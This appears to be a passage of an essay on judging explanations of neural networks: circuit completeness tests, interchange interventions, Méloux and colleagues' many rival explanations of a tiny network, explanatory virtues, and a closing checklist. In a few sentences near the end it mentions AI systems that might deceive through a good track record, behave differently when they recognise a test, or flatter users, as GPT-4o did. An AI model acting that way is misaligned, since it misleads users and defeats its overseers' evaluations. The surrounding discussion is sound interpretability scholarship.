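- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small for *every* set *K* of parts of the circuit. Damage has the same effect on the circuit as on the network.
- **Minimality:** for every part *v* of the circuit, there is some set *K* of other parts for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large. Every part makes a difference in some condition.

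The tests disable sets of components *K* because a network may contain backups. Suppose head A alone produces a network's score of 3.5, and head B takes over if A fails, giving a score of 3.0. A circuit containing only A also scores 3.5, so it is perfectly faithful. But with A disabled, the circuit scores 0 and the network 3.0, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B fixes this. Removing B from the larger circuit has no effect while A is working, but with A disabled it lowers the score from 3.0 to 0, so B passes the minimality test.

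A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets *K*, so researchers have to search for the ones that do the most harm. Wang and colleagues' circuit did much better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests, so the explanation is missing something that matters when parts of the network are disabled.

The explanation is also incomplete in a way that none of these scores measures. The researchers left the network's layers of ordinary neurons running throughout. Disabling any one of these layers after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads can't be the whole mechanism.

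### Swapping values between two runs

Another way to test an explanation is to write it as an algorithm and check whether the network responds to changes as the algorithm would. Exclusive-or, for example, takes two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it computes *P*, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and *Q*, which is 1 if both are, and then outputs 1 if *P* is 1 and *Q* is 0.

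On the inputs 1 and 1, both *P* and *Q* are 1, so the output is 0. On 0 and 1, *Q* is 0. If we run the algorithm on 1 and 1 but set *Q* to 0, its value from the other run, the output becomes 1. We then run the network on 1 and 1, but copy in the activity of the neurons that supposedly hold *Q* from its run on 0 and 1. If they do hold *Q*, the network's output should also change to 1.

Repeating this for every pair of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

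IIA = (pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs)

There are four possible inputs and so 16 pairs. If the network and the algorithm agree on 14, the IIA is 0.875.

This test is stricter than comparing outputs, and it resembles replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A perfect score would seem to show that the network runs the algorithm.

### 45,702 explanations of one small network

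Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation can meet such standards. They call a standard *identifiable* if two incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can't both meet it. To test this, they trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to try almost every possible explanation.

They first ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 with no errors. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates fitted together into a working exclusive-or. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, or 45,543 in total.

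They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm. Together with the explanations from the first direction, this makes 45,702, most of them incompatible with one another.

A neuron from another of their exclusive-or networks helps show why there are so many readings. To read the neuron as a logic gate, we have to choose a threshold of activity above which it counts as "on". With the threshold at 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0, so it computes "neither". With the threshold at −0.003, it is on unless both inputs are 1, so it computes "not both". Both readings fit into complete explanations of the same circuit.

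A critic could say that this neuron has one correct description, which is that its activity falls as the number of 1s rises, and that the researchers created the ambiguity by insisting on two-valued gates. This is a strong objection to the figure of 45,543. Some of the 85 circuits may also be smaller circuits with useless parts added, and a minimality test would remove those. A completeness test might remove more, because a circuit that works by itself isn't necessarily the one the whole network relies on.

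None of this explains the 159 mappings, which passed a test based on interventions. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They also think it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more part.

The problem of multiple valid explanations got worse in larger networks. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

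More encouragingly, when the researchers trained a network to compute several logic functions at once, it had fewer explanations for each, though the improvement stopped at about four functions. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, so it might also have fewer rival explanations. Nobody has shown that it does, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should demonstrate it.

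### Mappings that fit anything

In the exclusive-or experiment, each variable of an algorithm corresponded to particular neurons. Language models spread information over many neurons, so researchers who study them usually allow a more flexible correspondence. They first transform the network's activity with an alignment map, then look for the algorithm's variables in the result.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be as complicated as we like, we can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs put the network into different internal states. Roughly, a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. It can attach the label "John is the repeated name" to exactly the right states, even if nothing in the network computes which name is repeated.

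They confirmed this on Wang and colleagues' task. With powerful maps, they got an IIA of 100% for language models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with trained models too small to do the task. The perfect score came from the map and was not evidence of what the network had learned. Israeli and Goldenfeld's reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 had the same fault, because they could choose a projection that was certain to pass the test.

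Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which match each variable to fixed directions in the network's activity. A stricter rule would give each variable its own neurons. Either rule keeps the map from doing all the computation itself, but there is growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues, whose title refers to this dilemma, know of no principled way to decide how much accuracy should justify a more complicated map.

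Their results still suggest a useful check, because they could get a perfect score with simpler maps as training went on. Researchers can run the same method on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores along with the complexity of the map. If the method does just as well on random weights, its score is not evidence that the network learned the algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving anything out. This requirement is similar to Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

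### Is there one explanation to find?

Researchers have already published conflicting explanations of the same network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with two studies of one model that had learned an algorithmic task. Each study proposed an apparently valid mechanism, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a fact about which mechanism is right. In their view, a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the computations it performs on its learned representations. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its steps match the network's activity layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is a stronger requirement than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs.

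They argue for this by adapting a well-known argument about science. Physics accurately predicts things nobody has yet observed, which would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Networks also make accurate predictions about new data, so it would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world. And if a researcher's explanation predicts a network's activity at every layer and still holds when the researcher intervenes on the network, it would be a miracle if the explanation were completely wrong.

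This is a good reason to expect structure inside a successful network, but a weaker reason to expect that only one explanation fits it. Méloux and colleagues' networks computed exclusive-or correctly and still had thousands of explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that most of those explanations don't match the networks' activity closely, since reading a neuron as on or off discards information. But the closest match is a list of every multiplication the network performs, which they agree is a poor explanation because it is neither short nor illuminating. A good explanation therefore has to leave things out, and people can disagree about what to leave out.

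Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this. They hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and what that person wants to do. Their position is easier to defend if it means that a single computation has more than one good description.

They set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- It is *model-level*, meaning that it explains the network and not the wider system that samples its words or gives it tools.
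- It is *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output.
- It is *falsifiable*, meaning that it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

These conditions exclude a lot of useful work. For instance, METR's account of 700 cooperating agents isn't a model-level explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that groups of agents may behave in ways that no analysis of a single network explains well.

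### Choosing between explanations that pass

Ayonrinde and Jaburi list further virtues for explanations that meet all four conditions. They take these virtues from several philosophical accounts of science and regard them as signs that an explanation is true. In the table, *E* is the explanation.

| Virtue | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *E* fits the data used to build it | P(old data given *E*) |
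| Precision | *E* rules out many possible results | Expected log-probability of the data if *E* is true |
| Prior | *E* fits what we already know | P(*E* given background knowledge) |
| Descriptiveness and power | *E* accounts for single observations, in the actual data and in expectation | Sum of the log-probabilities of each observation |
| Co-explanation and unification | *E* connects observations, in the actual data and in expectation | Log-probability of all the data together, minus the sum above |
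| Consistency | *E* contains no contradiction | Yes or no |
| Simplicity | *E* is short or has few parts | Number of parts, length of description, or length of the shortest program that produces it |
| Fruitfulness | *E* fits data that nobody had when building it | P(new data given *E*) |
| Falsifiability | *E* makes testable predictions | No formula |
| Being hard to vary | No small change to *E* improves it | log(accuracy) − complexity is at a local maximum |
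| Lawfulness | *E* appeals to general principles | No formula |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. Requiring an explanation to be hard to vary guards against ad hoc exceptions. Suppose an explanation gives a puzzling output a probability of 1/8, and we add an exception that predicts it with certainty. The exception improves the fit by log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it takes 20 bits to write down, the explanation is 17 bits worse overall. But if the same 20-bit addition also predicts nine other outputs that each had a probability of 1/8, it improves the fit by 30 bits in total and is worth including.

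Circuit explanations do well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on co-explanation, unification and lawfulness, because researchers tend to study one circuit at a time. There are few general principles about which circuits a network will have.

The list of virtues makes disagreements clearer but doesn't always settle them. Virtues can conflict, as when a more accurate explanation is also more complicated. Nobody has agreed on how to measure simplicity in a network or how much it should count.

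### Prediction and control may be enough

On a pragmatic view, it doesn't matter that several explanations fit, as long as the one we have lets us predict and control the system. Physicists, for example, don't have to choose between Lagrange's and Hamilton's equations of motion, which refer to different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

This view played a part in a dispute about a method that searches a network for an algorithm's variables. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that an intervention can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The output then changes as predicted, but the explanation misrepresents how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, among other things, that explanations from their method still allow people to predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once each side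 says what its explanations are for.

Whether an explanation is adequate seems to depend on its purpose, but the purpose has to be quite specific. Two engineers might both describe their purpose as control, when one wants to change a network's output and the other wants an alarm that goes off when the network does something by itself. A dormant pathway can be used for the first purpose but not the second, because it will be inactive when the network acts by itself.

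The pluralism of Williams and colleagues gives a different reason not to worry when features split into narrower ones. Coarse and fine features may suit different purposes, although many researchers see the splitting as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features.

This is convincing when the explanations are at different levels. "Find the state, then find its capital" is compatible with an account of the neurons involved. It helps less with Méloux and colleagues' results, because they held the purpose and the type of simplification constant. Their explanations are all at the same level and conflict about which algorithm the network runs, or where in the network it runs.

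Williams and colleagues, more practically, suggest studying how a system behaves in unusual cases and how it breaks down. Different algorithms often fail differently, which is why researchers expected pizza networks, but not clock networks, to struggle with some pairs of numbers. If two explanations imply different behavior in such a case, we can test them. Choosing between them has no practical consequences if they imply the same results for every case and every intervention that anyone cares about.

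### Trusting a system nobody can explain

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if the process that produces them is reliable, even if the scientists can't follow its steps. They call this position computational reliabilism. They look for evidence of reliability in verification and validation, in whether results survive changes to the model, in the record of past successes and failures, and in the judgement of experts.

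People often trust things because they have proved reliable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, also fits how scientists use climate models.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that a record of success is a poor substitute for reasons. If an AI system recommends a share, a buyer may want to know what is good about the company, not only that earlier tips made money. Reasons matter more if the system might have aims of its own, because a good record could then be part of a deception. They also point out that a network has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a record of its behaviour is always incomplete.

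The second point applies to simulations too, and Durán and Formanek can answer that a system is only ever reliable under certain conditions. A weather model's record justifies trusting it for the kinds of weather it has forecast. Their argument is good where new cases resemble old ones and nothing is trying to exploit conditions the record doesn't cover. It is much weaker for a chatbot whose users look for ways around its rules, or for an agent that may behave differently when it recognises a test. Good test results can also mislead, as OpenAI's did for the flattering version of GPT-4o.

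The reliability of the method still matters, because we also need a reason to trust the explanation. Most people who read about a circuit can't check it themselves, so they depend on the track record of the method that found it. That is another reason to try such methods on hand-written networks first.

Some researchers have tried to turn explanations into guarantees. In the compact proofs approach, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, a program uses a network's weights and an explanation to calculate a minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation makes the calculation faster and the minimum closer to the true accuracy. Without an explanation, the program can only run the network on every possible input. The approach provides both justified trust in the network and a test of the explanation, but according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees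 for much larger models.

### Opacity or a weak link to the world

Scientists also use opaque models to learn about phenomena outside the model, such as disease or segregation. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to this is *link uncertainty*, not opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

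We can learn from Schelling's model without knowing how it was programmed, but to learn about a real city from it, we need evidence of why people there move. Sullivan makes the same point about trained networks. Doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if they can't follow its calculations. Another network appeared to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There was little independent evidence for the proposed biological link between faces and sexual orientation, so the network's accuracy didn't show why its predictions worked.

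Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan is right only about a weak kind of understanding. They argue that scientists need to understand a network itself to explain a phenomenon with its help.

The model of tags and tolerance supports Räz and Beisbart's argument. Someone who accepted its published explanation would have looked for evidence that people help those who are similar to them. Edmonds and Hales showed that the simulated agents were helping exact copies of themselves, so such evidence would have supported the wrong link. Similarly, a network might detect cancer partly from the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles. Until we find out what the network uses, we don't know which link needs evidence.

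Sullivan's argument still holds for anyone who wants to use a model to learn about the world, because even a perfect understanding of the model doesn't establish the link between the model and the world. Someone repairing a program can ignore that link, because they want to understand the program itself.

### A checklist

The steps below start with the ones that take the least work, and an explanation that fails an early step may not be worth testing further.

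1. Write down the purpose, and how exact the explanation has to be.
2. Derive a prediction that could turn out false.
3. Test the explanation on cases that nobody used to build it.
4. Change the parts it mentions, then the parts it leaves out.
5. Repeat the test on a control where the explanation ought to fail, such as an untrained network.
6. Look for a rival at the same level, and for a case where the two disagree. If there is no such case, prefer the one that is simpler and harder to vary.
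7. If the explanation is supposed to apply to the world, look for independent evidence of the link.
8. Write down the range of cases in which it has passed.

The table applies these steps to three explanations: that MYCIN ruled out steroids because the physician had said the patient was not a compromised host, that mild preferences separate Schelling's agents, and that GPT-2 small discards the repeated name.

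| Step | MYCIN trace | Schelling run | GPT-2 circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Find the answer or rule to correct | Understand how separation can arise | Understand how the model picks a name |
| 2. Prediction | If the physician answers yes, Rule 395 will no longer rule out steroids | If agents don't mind who their neighbours are, nobody will move | If no name is repeated, the model will have no clear favourite |
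| 3. New cases | Run other patients | Run several dozen random starts | Try new names and sentence forms |
| 4. Changes | Change the answer, then other answers that should not matter | Change the threshold, then the shape of the grid | Disable name movers (backups take over), then heads outside the circuit |
| 5. Control | Without Rule 395, MYCIN should ask about steroids | If agents move at random, they should stay mixed | The same heads should fail in an untrained copy |
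| 6. Rivals | None about which rules fired | Strong preferences, income or discrimination could give the same pattern | Other circuits or algorithms may score as well |
| 7. Link to the world | Medical evidence for the rules | Evidence of why people move | Not needed for a claim about GPT-2 |
| 8. Range | Good for debugging this consultation, but not for teaching medicine | Shows that mild preferences are enough in the model, but not what happened in any city | Good for most of the task on sentences of this kind, but no guarantee when parts fail |
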